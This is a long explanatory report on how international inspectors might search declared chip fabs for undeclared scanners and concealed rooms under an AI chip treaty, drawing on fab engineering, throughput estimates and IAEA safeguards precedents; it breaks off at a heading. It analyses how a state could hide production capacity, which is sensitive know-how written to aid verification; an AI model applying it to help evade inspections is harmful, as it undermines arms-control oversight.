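# Inspecting declared chip fabs for undeclared machines and concealed rooms

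## Chip fabs and the proposal to inspect them

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. A small number of fabs produce AI chips, the high-end chips that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. If states agreed to limit or track those chips, each would want assurance that the others were not secretly making more. Researchers have proposed that states declare their fabs by reporting each plant's location, machines and room layout, and that international inspectors then visit to check the reports.

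A state could install an undeclared machine in a declared fab, or build a room there that appears on no floor plan. Two kinds of inspection address this. An undeclared-item inspection searches a declared site for machines or chips missing from the declaration. Design information verification (DIV) checks on site that a building matches its declared design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already carries out DIV at civil nuclear facilities. The idea of doing either inspection at a fab comes from research papers.

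### How a fab makes a chip

The raw material is the wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern fabs and less than a millimetre thick. Machines build circuits on its surface one layer at a time. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator, and another tool spreads a light-sensitive coating called photoresist on top. A lithography machine called a scanner then projects a shrunken image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto the resist. A chemical developer washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern behind. An etching tool cuts into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. After cleaning, the wafer goes back for its next layer.

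An advanced chip takes dozens of these layers. Other steps between layers implant atoms to change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, or measure whether the last step worked. A wafer typically spends around three months in the fab and passes through many hundreds of steps, returning repeatedly to the same kinds of machine. A fab therefore needs enough coaters, etchers and measuring tools to keep its scanners busy. A single undeclared scanner would be of little use to a state unless the state could also use declared machines nearby or hide the other machines it needed.

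Scanners get most of the attention in arms-control proposals because they limit how fine a pattern can be. The older advanced models use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. Air absorbs EUV light, so these machines have to work in a vacuum, and they steer the light with mirrors. An EUV scanner is about as big as a bus. Exposing the same layer several times with a DUV scanner is slower and yields a smaller share of working chips, but it can also produce fairly fine features, so an inspector who looked only for EUV machines would miss this method.

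The production floor is a cleanroom, where filtered air flows constantly downward because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. Small vehicles on overhead rails carry wafers from machine to machine in sealed pods. The level below, called the subfab, holds vacuum pumps, power supplies, chillers and gas equipment. Most large machines in the cleanroom have supporting equipment in the subfab, connected by pipes and cables that run through the floor.

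A finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit. After testing, a saw cuts the wafer into dies, each of which is one chip. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a later stage called advanced packaging, a machine mounts the logic die beside stacks of HBM on a base that wires them together. The memory comes from other fabs, and the packaging usually happens in another building or another country. A state that ran a secret machine at a logic fab would still have to find memory and a packaging line for the extra wafers.

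### Why an agreement would track chips and machines

Developing AI takes skilled people, data, algorithms and computing hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that hardware is the easiest of these to govern. Inspectors can count chips, but a state would find it much harder to prove that it had not copied a data set.

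In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would track each chip from its manufacture onward, starting at the fab. They think searching for secret data centres instead would be a weaker approach. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, of which only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, and developers may learn to split one large training run among many modest sites so that no single building stands out. A missing chip is also hard to find, because from a distance it looks like any other computer hardware and has no detectable signature comparable to plutonium's radiation.

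The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would depend on that tracking. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. By the paper's figures, someone with 16 such chips would need about two years to reach the banned threshold. At the same rate per chip, 1,600 chips would need about a week if they worked together without loss. The treaty can therefore withstand small unregistered holdings, but it fails if a state has a steady supply of unregistered chips, which an undeclared production line could provide.

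The draft is stricter about chip-making machines than about chips. Member states could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, but selling machines would require consensus in the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' reason is that an AI chip typically stays in use for a few years, while a country that acquires production capacity can keep making chips long after it has left the treaty.

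Inspection looks practicable because the supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on so few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV scanners, and two or three companies dominate HBM. Most AI chips were made on versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants supported. Scher and Thiergart, counting more broadly, had estimated that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and the industry keeps opening new plants. Scher and colleagues also point to an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

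The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, by the same draft's count, while a fab inspectorate limited to the present leaders would have a short list of sites to visit. That list could grow, because the draft's monitoring duty extends to plants "potentially producing" AI chips, which could include a fab with good DUV scanners that makes phone processors today. The length of the list would depend on the precise definition, which the draft leaves to negotiators.

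Taiwan poses a separate difficulty because the most important fabs are there and China disputes its status. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that a similar arrangement could cover chips.

### Four routes to secret chips

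The proposal to search declared fabs for hidden machines comes from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker surveyed several decades of nuclear agreements to see which verification methods states had accepted, and adapted those methods to AI chips in an appendix.

His imagined treaty relies on each state declaring its cutting-edge AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation. The declaration gives their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, which are much like serial numbers. Each state also ensures that its chips have agreed design features, and keeps data-centre-quality chips in a few permitted kinds of place, such as data centres, storage facilities and the fabs themselves.

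Baker argues that requiring declarations helps even if a state lies, because the state must give details. If Russia reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, a visit to one base can expose a false figure, whereas refuting a national total requires knowing about many of the bases. For the same reason, a declaration that lists the machines at each fab is more useful than one that gives only the number a country owns.

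Baker then asks how a state could obtain chips outside the accounts. He finds four main routes and sets measures against each.

| Route | What the state does | Checks that Baker suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reported output | Declares its machines truthfully but understates how many chips they make | Instruments on the machines or their power systems; monitoring of material purchases; perimeter and portal monitoring |
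| Undeclared machines at declared fabs | Runs machines that its declaration omits | Undeclared-item inspections; DIV; monitoring of purchases of materials and machines; perimeter and portal monitoring |
| Undeclared fabs | Builds a secret plant | Satellites and other remote sensing; monitoring of suppliers' sales; challenge inspections, which can go to nearly any suspect location |
| Diversion | Removes chips from data centres, stores, shipments or the sites that destroy old ones | Spot checks on randomly chosen chips; cameras; inspectors present at destruction |

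The checks used for the other routes are poorly suited to finding undeclared machines at declared fabs. An instrument on a declared machine records nothing about an undeclared one. Satellites can reveal the construction of a secret plant, but a large power supply and daily chemical deliveries are not suspicious at a declared fab. Inspectors probably have to go inside to find an extra machine.

Against this route Baker lists four measures:

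1. Undeclared-item inspections, in which inspectors look through the fab for chip-making machines missing from the declaration.
2. DIV at the fab, to detect secret rooms.
3. Monitoring of what the fab buys, to catch undeclared purchases of machines or manufacturing materials. Where a few suppliers dominate, cameras and perimeter checks at the suppliers' own sites could help.
4. Perimeter and portal monitoring, a continuous watch over the site's boundary and exits, to catch undeclared chips on their way out and machines or machine parts on their way in.

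Inspectors can learn from purchase records and gates that a machine may have arrived. The inspections and DIV deal with the building itself. Inspectors can find an undeclared machine by searching the rooms they know about, and DIV is meant to establish that no other rooms exist. Without DIV, they could search every room on the plan and still not know whether they had seen the whole plant.

The term "undeclared item inspection" is Baker's own, and he says it does not come from nuclear arms control. In the procedure he describes for data centres, inspectors count the chips in the declared server rooms and read the identifiers of a selection. They search areas that supposedly hold no chips, by eye and with detection equipment, and may leave cameras there afterwards. Some inspectors stand at the exits of rooms and of the building in case staff carry chips out of the search team's path. For fabs,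 he adds only that inspectors would look for machines instead of chips. A large scanner is much harder to move during a visit than a box of chips, which one person can carry, because technicians need weeks or months to remove it and set it up elsewhere. But inspectors would have to tell apart the many kinds of machine in a fab, whereas a server room contains rows of similar hardware.

DIV is an established term for checking nuclear facilities against the design information, including floor plans, that states give the IAEA. Inspectors do this during and after construction, by eye and with simple length-measuring tools and satellite images. Sometimes they bring equipment that can detect changes to a room or underground rooms nearby. According to Baker, the practice helps ensure that a plant's design does not make violations easy to hide, and it lets the IAEA plan its other inspections using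 accurate information.

He again says little about fabs beyond the aim of detecting secret rooms. He is more specific about data centres, and much of what he says there would also apply to fabs. The declaration could state the function of each room. Cameras and microphones left on site could detect building work, and satellites could watch for extensions. A concealed room is a usable space in or joined to a declared facility but absent from its declared design. These measures would make one hard to add after the first inspection, but the sensors would not help find one that already existed when the inspectors arrived.

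Baker calls the scheme "not a policy suggestion". He describes it to show that states could check chip accounts mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, which he prefers because more is known about whether governments will tolerate them. He says this is not enough for an overall recommendation, and he leaves open exactly which chips and equipment would need monitoring. His favourable rating of the scheme's reliability also calls for caution, because it refers to several layers of checks working together, and no inspector has tried the fab layers.

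### What later proposals add

Later writers still proposed fab inspections, but mostly for other purposes, such as estimating how many chips a country can make. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors record which lithography machines a plant has, since these indicate what kinds of chip it can produce. Inspectors would then use the number of machines or the plant's floor area to put an upper bound on its output. This method is cheap and requires little access, but it depends completely on the count. If the plant has a lithography machine in a room the inspectors weren't shown, its true output can exceed the estimated maximum. The paper's table of ways to defeat each method lists "Concealing unauthorized manufacturing capabilities" under fab inspections.

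Scher and Thiergart come closer to addressing the problem of hidden machines. Their table of verification methods includes inspections to check that a fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution. Inspectors' methods would include visits, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart have in mind states willing to spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. This is a useful standard for any fab inspection, because a state with that budget can afford false walls and a second set of purchase records.

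The other purpose is to check the chips themselves. Some agreements would require chips with built-in mechanisms, for example to report their location, and a fab could secretly leave these out or build in a way around them. Wasil and colleagues would let inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production. Harack and colleagues also name fabrication as a choke point where verifiers could confirm that hardware matches its expected design, though they outline the problem without claiming to solve it. These checks would help somewhat by bringing inspectors into the building, but inspectors sampling declared wafers would have no particular reason to search for concealed rooms.

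The draft treaty goes furthest in making fab monitoring an obligation. Its Article VI would require monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring was infeasible, AI chip production would have to stop until monitoring became possible, which would give fab owners a strong commercial reason to let inspectors in.

As precedent for Article VI, Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which provided for thirteen years of inspections at former missile production sites. Inspectors carrying out continuous monitoring under the treaty worked at the gates, where they could weigh and in some cases X-ray departing vehicles, but they did not go inside the plants. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for perimeter and portal monitoring at a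 fab, but a poor one for searching its rooms. The chemical weapons inspections that Wasil and colleagues mention are a closer precedent for searching a fab, because inspectors tour working industrial plants, agree on an inspection plan, examine the site and review its records.

Scher and colleagues also concede that chips are harder to monitor than missiles, because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do. They expect inspectors to recognise current AI chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. At a logic fab, the memory is not there to see, because it is joined to the die only during packaging. To tell whether a wafer was meant for AI, an inspector would have to study its circuit pattern, which chip companies guard closely. One argument for looking for undeclared machines is that inspectors can do so without determining whether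 a wafer is meant for AI.

Little has been written about how an inspection team would do the work. Wasil and colleagues describe fab inspections in a few paragraphs. The draft treaty defines chip manufacturing equipment to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging tools, but leaves the complete list, the monitoring methods and the definition of a production facility to annexes. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

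## What a hidden machine or room would produce and need

A state that wanted secret output from a declared fab could add one machine to a line inspectors already know about, or build a complete second line in a concealed room. A second line costs billions of dollars and needs a lot of floor space. A single machine is far cheaper, and in the right place it can still add tens of thousands of chips a month.

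### One extra machine or a second line

A fab's output is limited by whichever kind of machine runs out of time first. Suppose a declared line has ten EUV scanners running day and night, and its etchers, coaters and measuring tools have ten percent of their time to spare. An eleventh scanner would let the fab process ten percent more wafers without buying anything else. If the other machines had only three percent to spare, output would rise by three percent and the eleventh scanner would stand idle most of the time.

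Hidden machines other than scanners can also raise a fab's output. Where etching is the bottleneck, one undeclared etcher raises output until the scanners or some other machines reach capacity. An inspector who checked every scanner but nothing else would miss the etcher, and the fab's managers know much better than any visitor which machines limit output.

If an extra scanner prints some layers of a wafer and other scanners print the rest, its layers must also line up almost perfectly with theirs. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by the scanner maker ASML, puts the permitted mismatch between machines at 1.1 nanometres for one EUV model and 0.9 for its successor. A scanner assembled from spare parts would probably be far less accurate, so for the finest layers the extra machine would have to be a recent commercial model, the kind whose sale is easiest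 to trace.

An undeclared scanner in a declared line sends more wafers through the declared etchers than the declared scanners could have exposed, and the etchers' records may show it. A complete second line leaves no such mismatch because its wafers never touch a declared machine, but the state has to obtain and house every kind of machine that chip-making requires.

In an intermediate arrangement, a concealed room holds a few machines and exchanges wafers with the declared line. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes a physically similar but unconcealed arrangement, in which an automated overhead track carries wafers between two neighbouring fabs of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. US sanctions covered one building, while the other could import many foreign machines for older kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues argue that the track makes the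 two buildings one fab in practice. They infer the sharing from the layout and don't document any particular wafer crossing over, but the track shows that a machine can serve a production line from another building. They add that an owner can have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later.

### The output of one EUV scanner

A scanner has to expose each wafer once for every layer it prints, so its monthly capacity in finished wafers is much lower than its hourly speed suggests:

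*wafers a month = wafers per hour × 720 × availability ÷ exposures per wafer*

Here 720 is the number of hours in thirty days, and availability is the share of that time in which the machine is fit to run. Maas and colleagues give a specification of 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D, ASML's main production model when they presented. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reports that ASML gave an average availability of 75 percent for its EUV machines in 2019. At those values, a scanner would make 160 × 720 × 0.75 = 86,400 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, one scanner supports about 6,200 wafers a month.

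The 14 exposures are an assumption, as are the 60 large dies per wafer and the 70 percent yield (the share of dies that work). Sixty dies is reasonable given the wafer's geometry. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 dies of 800 square millimetres if none were lost. A standard allowance for incomplete dies at the round edge reduces this to about 65, and the saw cuts between dies take up some space too. On these assumptions, one scanner supports about 260,000 working dies a month, or 360 an hour.

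A developer with about 1,600 H100-class chips could reach the draft treaty's banned training threshold in roughly a week. At 360 dies an hour, the scanner would expose enough wafers for that many chips in under four and a half hours. Patel and colleagues put the largest AI training clusters of October 2024 at about 100,000 chips, so a month's output would have been enough for more than two of them. Some newer AI chips join two large dies, so the same number of dies would make half as many chips.

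The example implies 2,880 exposures a day, which is optimistic. Maas and colleagues report that the best week any single machine had achieved averaged just over 2,900 a day. Only 51 machines made more than half a million exposures in 2022, although ASML had shipped 181 by the end of that year. Between the end of 2022 and the end of March 2023, cumulative exposures rose from 111 million to 124 million, while machines shipped rose from 181 to 190. That is roughly 23,400 exposures per machine per month, though this average includes machines that customers were still installing or using for research.

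| Case | Exposures a month | Wafers a month | Working dies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: 160 an hour, 75 percent availability | 86,400 | 6,200 | 259,000 |
| Record week, kept up for a month | 87,000 | 6,200 | 261,000 |
| A machine making 500,000 exposures a year | 41,700 | 3,000 | 125,000 |
| Average of all machines shipped, early 2023 | 23,400 | 1,700 | 70,000 |
| Newer model: 230 an hour, 75 percent availability | 124,200 | 8,900 | 373,000 |

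*All rows assume 14 exposures a wafer, 60 dies a wafer and 70 percent yield.*

For a hidden machine, 125,000 dies a month is a more sensible planning figure than 260,000, because the state would struggle to get the manufacturer's engineers to visit, although it could offset some of the loss by dedicating the scanner to one product. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed inputs. With 20 exposures a wafer and 50 percent yield, a machine that makes half a million exposures a year supports about 62,000 dies a month. A machine running at 230 exposures an hour and 85 percent availability, with 10 exposures a wafer and 90 percent yield, would support about 760,000. Even at the bottom of this range, the scanner would need less than a day to expose enough wafers for 1,600 chips.

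Hourly speed depends on the job, because a layer that needs more light takes longer to expose. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* page rates that older machine at 170 wafers an hour at one dose of light and 135 at a higher one. New models also take time to reach their advertised speed. In 2024 Intel expected more than 200 wafers an hour from ASML's EXE:5200B, a "High-NA" EUV scanner whose redesigned optics print finer features. TrendForce (2026), summarising Taiwanese press reports, put its achieved rate at 135.

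Counting machines can also miss output gained through upgrades. The table's rate for the NXE:3800E, 230 wafers an hour, is the current figure in ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. The machine first shipped at 195 an hour, with 230 available as an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Upgrading ten scanners would add 350 wafers an hour, nearly as much as adding two scanners of the original speed. A fab could therefore hide a scanner's worth of output while keeping to its declared number of scanners, so a useful declaration would have to include each machine's upgrade level.

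### What could limit output first

One EUV scanner can't make a chip alone. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a committee of the US Congress that DUV scanners "pattern most layers of every modern chip", and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* page presents EUV as complementary to the company's DUV machines. The 6,200 wafers would need DUV exposures for their remaining layers, and etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement for every layer. If the other machines in the ten-scanner line described above had only three percent spare time, an eleventh scanner would add about 1,850 wafers a month (about 78,000 working dies) instead of 6,200.

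Memory may be a tighter limit. If each logic die needed five stacks of HBM, which is close to current designs, 125,000 dies would need 625,000 stacks a month, and a treaty would monitor the few companies that make them. The state would also need advanced packaging for every die. A shortage of either would delay the finished chips, but the hidden scanner would still be a threat. Dies keep well in storage, so a state could stockpile them for a year while it looked for memory, or until it left the agreement.

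An undeclared EUV scanner could support anywhere from a few thousand to several hundred thousand extra dies a month, depending on the machines around it. The total depends just as much on how long the scanner has been running. At 125,000 dies a month, one that went undetected for a year would have supported 1.5 million.

### Doing the same work with DUV scanners

Chinese chipmakers have shown that repeated DUV exposures are good enough to make AI chips. McGuire says the Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 at American urging. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had still processed tens of thousands of wafers for the main die of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by late 2024. SMIC used roughly seven- and six-nanometre processes. McGuire doubts that China can make chips at five nanometres or below without EUV.

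The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much production one DUV scanner could support. Suppose each of the 14 fine layers takes three DUV exposures, making 42 in all, and the scanner handles 250 wafers an hour at 75 percent availability. It then supports about 3,200 wafers a month, roughly half as many as the EUV scanner in the worked example. The extra steps create more chances for defects, so suppose yield falls to 40 percent. The scanner would then support about 77,000 working dies a month, or 58,000 with four exposures per layer. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the calculation again leaves out the coarser layers.

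Slower production also requires more equipment. Each additional exposure needs another round of coating and developing, and often deposition and etching as well. Tom's Hardware reports that production without EUV takes significantly longer and that yields may be too low for volume production. Patel and colleagues also report rumours of poor yields, especially on large dies. A state making chips without EUV would need perhaps two hidden scanners to replace one EUV machine on the fine layers, and many more of the ordinary machines that inspectors are less likely to recognise.

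The scanners, however, may be easier to get. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, leads a project to mass-produce DUV scanners. The company has no website and has published nothing about its work. The news outlet The Information reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Potkin's source said the design needs further testing and remains far behind ASML's, and JP Morgan analysts doubted that a handful of machines amounted to equipment fit for high-volume production. But inspectors who relied on ASML's sales records to learn which scanners exist would miss these machines.

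### What an EUV scanner needs from a building

The installation of Intel's first EUV scanner in Ireland illustrates what a concealed installation would involve. The scanner arrived in March 2022 at Fab 34, a new plant in Leixlip. According to an account from Intel published by Engineers Ireland, four cargo planes brought the machine from Oregon in pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes, and more than 35 trucks carried it over the last stretch. More than 100 ASML staff helped assemble it, alongside Intel's engineers and contractors.

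Intel's building needed 18 months of design and construction before it could receive the EUV scanner. The scanner occupies four levels, with its main body in the cleanroom, supporting equipment in the subfab and basement below, and a built-in crane in the ceiling above. Intel raised the standard ceiling height by ten feet to fit the crane. About 700 connections supply the machine with electricity, chemicals, gases and other services. A false wall in the cleanroom would hide only one of the four levels, so a concealed room for an EUV scanner would have to extend through all of them.

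High-NA machines are about as hard to move and install. Intel received the first at its Oregon research site in more than 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers, and says the machine weighs over 150 tonnes in total. Installation took 250 engineers six months, according to Data Center Knowledge's *ASML Shows Off $380M, 165-Ton Machine Behind AI Shift*. TrendForce counted only ten of these scanners in operation in September 2026 and three more in transit or being installed, so an inspectorate could keep a file on each one.

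Power is easier to estimate because several sources give similar figures. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* page says the NXE:3800E used 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass in 2025, which is about 1.2 megawatts at 220 wafers an hour. The consultancy TechInsights estimates in *EUV Lithography* that each machine uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 1.2 megawatts. For High-NA machines, van Gerven (2025) cites up to 12.2 gigawatt-hours a year in *Shining brighter*, an average of about 1.4 megawatts. ASML has cut the energy used per wafer pass by more than half since 2018, but it has also made the machines faster, and each one still draws more than a megawatt.

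Nearly all that power ends up as heat, which water and chillers have to carry away. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), an engineer recalls an early company estimate of 1.3 megawatts per machine, much of it for cooling and for the flow of hydrogen that stops contamination from building up inside. He also says the supporting facilities for lithography needed as much space as the production lines, so someone planning a concealed room would have to find space for them too.

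The scanner also needs a very steady floor, since it aligns layers to about a nanometre. At Leixlip it stands on its own pedestal. A storeroom, a corner of an office block or a space next to heavy pumps could not easily provide the same stability.

These demands make it hard to fit an EUV scanner into a space that wasn't designed for one, but they are a much smaller obstacle if the fab's designers included an extra bay from the start, with its own pedestal, crane and connections. The deliveries would also look normal at a plant that was already receiving declared scanners, and the extra electricity use might not stand out either. Tom's Hardware puts EUV machines at about 11 percent of the electricity use of a fab that has them. At that ratio, a fab with ten scanners draws about 110 megawatts, and an eleventh would add little more than one percent. Utility readings are therefore more useful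 for detecting a hidden production line than a single hidden scanner.

A DUV scanner needs less from the building than an EUV scanner does. It still needs a laser, cooling, very clean surroundings and a stable floor, but not a huge vacuum chamber or the hydrogen that protects EUV mirrors. The best place to hide one is probably an ordinary scanner bay, because a declared fab will already have many DUV scanners and one more could go unnoticed.

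Most other machines in a fab are smaller and more numerous than EUV scanners. Etchers, deposition tools, cleaning stations and measuring instruments are the least conspicuous things a state could add to a declared line. They sit in rows of similar enclosures, so an inspector would need to check their identifiers closely against a list of declared machines to find an undeclared one. As the bottleneck example showed, adding one of these machines can matter as much as adding a scanner when the existing scanners have spare hours.

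### The size of a complete hidden line

A complete production line is too large to hide in a spare bay. A fab contains hundreds of machines, according to Tom's Hardware. An expansion of Intel's Oregon site that opened in 2022 added 270,000 square feet (about 25,000 square metres) of cleanroom for more than $3 billion. That is a large research plant, and a secret line could be smaller, but it would still need at least one of every kind of machine, including those it would use for only a few hours a week. Even if 100 machines were enough, and each took just 40 square metres including its share of the aisles, the cleanroom would cover 4,000 square metres. The number of machines and the area for each are guesses, and they leave out the supporting equipment.

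A complete line built around one EUV scanner would also draw about 11 megawatts of electricity, if the scanner accounts for about 11 percent of the line's consumption.

The two schemes differ just as sharply in cost. Tom's Hardware prices an NXE:3800E at roughly $180 million. McGuire puts equipment, including all the etching, deposition and measuring machines as well as the scanners, at 70 to 80 percent of an advanced fab's capital cost. An adversary with billions of dollars to spend, which is the case Scher and Thiergart have in mind, could afford either scheme. The extra scanner would still be better value wherever the declared line had spare capacity for it to use.

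Either scheme needs people to keep the machines running. McGuire argues that China probably could not keep operating its ASML DUV scanners without ASML's servicing. Most foreign machines on a hidden line would pose the same problem, because the state would have to let the manufacturer's technicians into the concealed room or train its own. Service staff visiting a declared fab might also notice an extra machine made by their company.

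### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A state might try to avoid foreign suppliers by building its own scanners, as China has secretly tried to do with EUV. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV scanner early that year. Two people familiar with the project said former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions. In July 2026, Potkin wrote that the machine was still years from production.

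The project's recruits received identity cards in false names and used those names at work so that others inside the compound would not learn who they were. Huawei coordinated a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers, and kept its own teams apart so that few people knew about the whole project. The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography equipment in October 2025.

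This project is the best public evidence that a state can build a very large chip-making machine without the outside world noticing, at least for a while. When Reuters described it, the project was about six years old and the prototype had existed for most of a year. It is also a warning against relying only on purchase records. ASML says in its 2025 report that nearly all the scanners of a type it introduced in the early 1990s are still in use, so an inspectorate that started by recording new sales would miss decades of equipment that a state could strip for parts.

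This case is weaker evidence about declared fabs, however, because the laboratory was under no inspection agreement and the builders never had to hide the machine from a visitor entitled to walk through the building. Hiding it would have been difficult, since it fills nearly an entire factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, which weighs 180 tons by Reuters' account, the team made its prototype many times larger to get more power. The optics also lag behind, because China has struggled to obtain mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. A scanner of this kind could hardly relieve a bottleneck in a modern line that tolerates a mismatch of only about a nanometre.

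A later version may be smaller and more precise. Until then, a hidden EUV scanner at a declared fab would almost certainly be built by ASML, unless it was the size of a production hall. Inspectors can't assume the same about DUV scanners, because a Chinese company has begun making its own.

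## How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared equipment at declared plants

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, just outside Baghdad. They checked the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, including two research reactors, and found nothing seriously wrong. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

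The inspectors were following the rules of Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement under which a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA. In routine inspections under such an agreement, inspectors visit "strategic points", agreed places in declared facilities where they can measure the material and compare it with the records. After inspecting a reactor, they had no routine right to look inside the building across the road. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection, but it needed grounds for one and knew little about Tuwaitha beyond what Iraq reported.

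After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors then established that Iraq had developed calutrons at Tuwaitha, machines that use large magnets to separate the lighter uranium atoms that a bomb needs from the heavier ones. Iraq had also irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the reactors that inspectors visited, and had extracted a few grams of plutonium in a laboratory on the site. The earlier inspections had missed both undeclared equipment in buildings that inspectors didn't enter and undeclared use of equipment they knew well. A fab inspectorate that saw only the declared machines could miss the same two things.

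### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building there, including workshops and warehouses as well as buildings that hold nuclear material. The description must give the building's use and, if that doesn't make the contents clear, the contents too. Under these rules Iraq would have had to put the calutron building on the map and either admit its purpose or give a false one that inspectors could check.

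Inspectors look for undeclared equipment through complementary access, which lets them ask to see any place on a nuclear site without first having evidence that something is wrong there. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on the site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another building at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. The IAEA's guide for states (2014) gives separate advice on preparing for each kind of visit. Once inside, inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples for traces of uranium and put seals on equipment.

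With 24 hours' notice, an operator could clear out papers and small equipment and clean the room, while two hours might be enough to move some boxes. Neither is long enough to dismantle a calutron or a scanner, so short notice matters most for wafers, chips and records.

The Protocol also forbids inspectors to check site declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they choose only a few buildings to visit. They might never visit a secret workshop if its description is dull and believable. Outside the site, inspectors generally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before they can ask for access. A state can also request managed access, which lets it cover equipment or fix the inspectors' route to protect secrets, provided that they can still make their check.

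A state that accepts the Protocol can later stop applying it. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). It resumed provisionally in January 2016 and stopped again on 23 February 2021. Iran's older safeguards agreement stayed in force throughout, so inspectors could still visit declared plants but lost the wider right to enter other buildings.

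### Why centrifuge plants resemble fabs

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride, a uranium compound that becomes a gas when warmed. The spinning separates the lighter isotope, uranium-235, from the heavier uranium-238, but only slightly, so engineers connect many centrifuges with pipes into a cascade. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to five percent, and bomb designers usually want around 90 percent.

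The same centrifuges can produce all of these grades, depending on what the operator feeds in and how the cascades are connected. An inspector who counted the right number of centrifuges could still miss a violation that involved adding only a few metres of pipe. Centrifuge designs are also secret, because companies compete and because the designs would help other countries make bombs. Inspectors therefore have to look closely at equipment that its owners would prefer they not see, as fab inspectors would.

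In December 2010 about 100 specialists from thirteen countries met in Washington to discuss how to design nuclear plants that are easier to inspect. The *Final Report of the Third International Meeting on Next Generation Safeguards* (Lockwood, Peranteau and colleagues, 2011) lists three things that inspectors at a centrifuge plant try to detect. The operator might divert declared uranium, use the declared machines to enrich undeclared uranium to reactor grade, or produce highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). Enriching undeclared uranium is much like running undeclared wafers through a declared fab, because all the machines are declared and only the output is hidden.

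Lockwood and colleagues also say that inspectors find it hard to establish a plant's enrichment capacity independently and have to start from the operator's declared figure. Fab inspectors would face the same difficulty.

### Unannounced visits to the cascade halls

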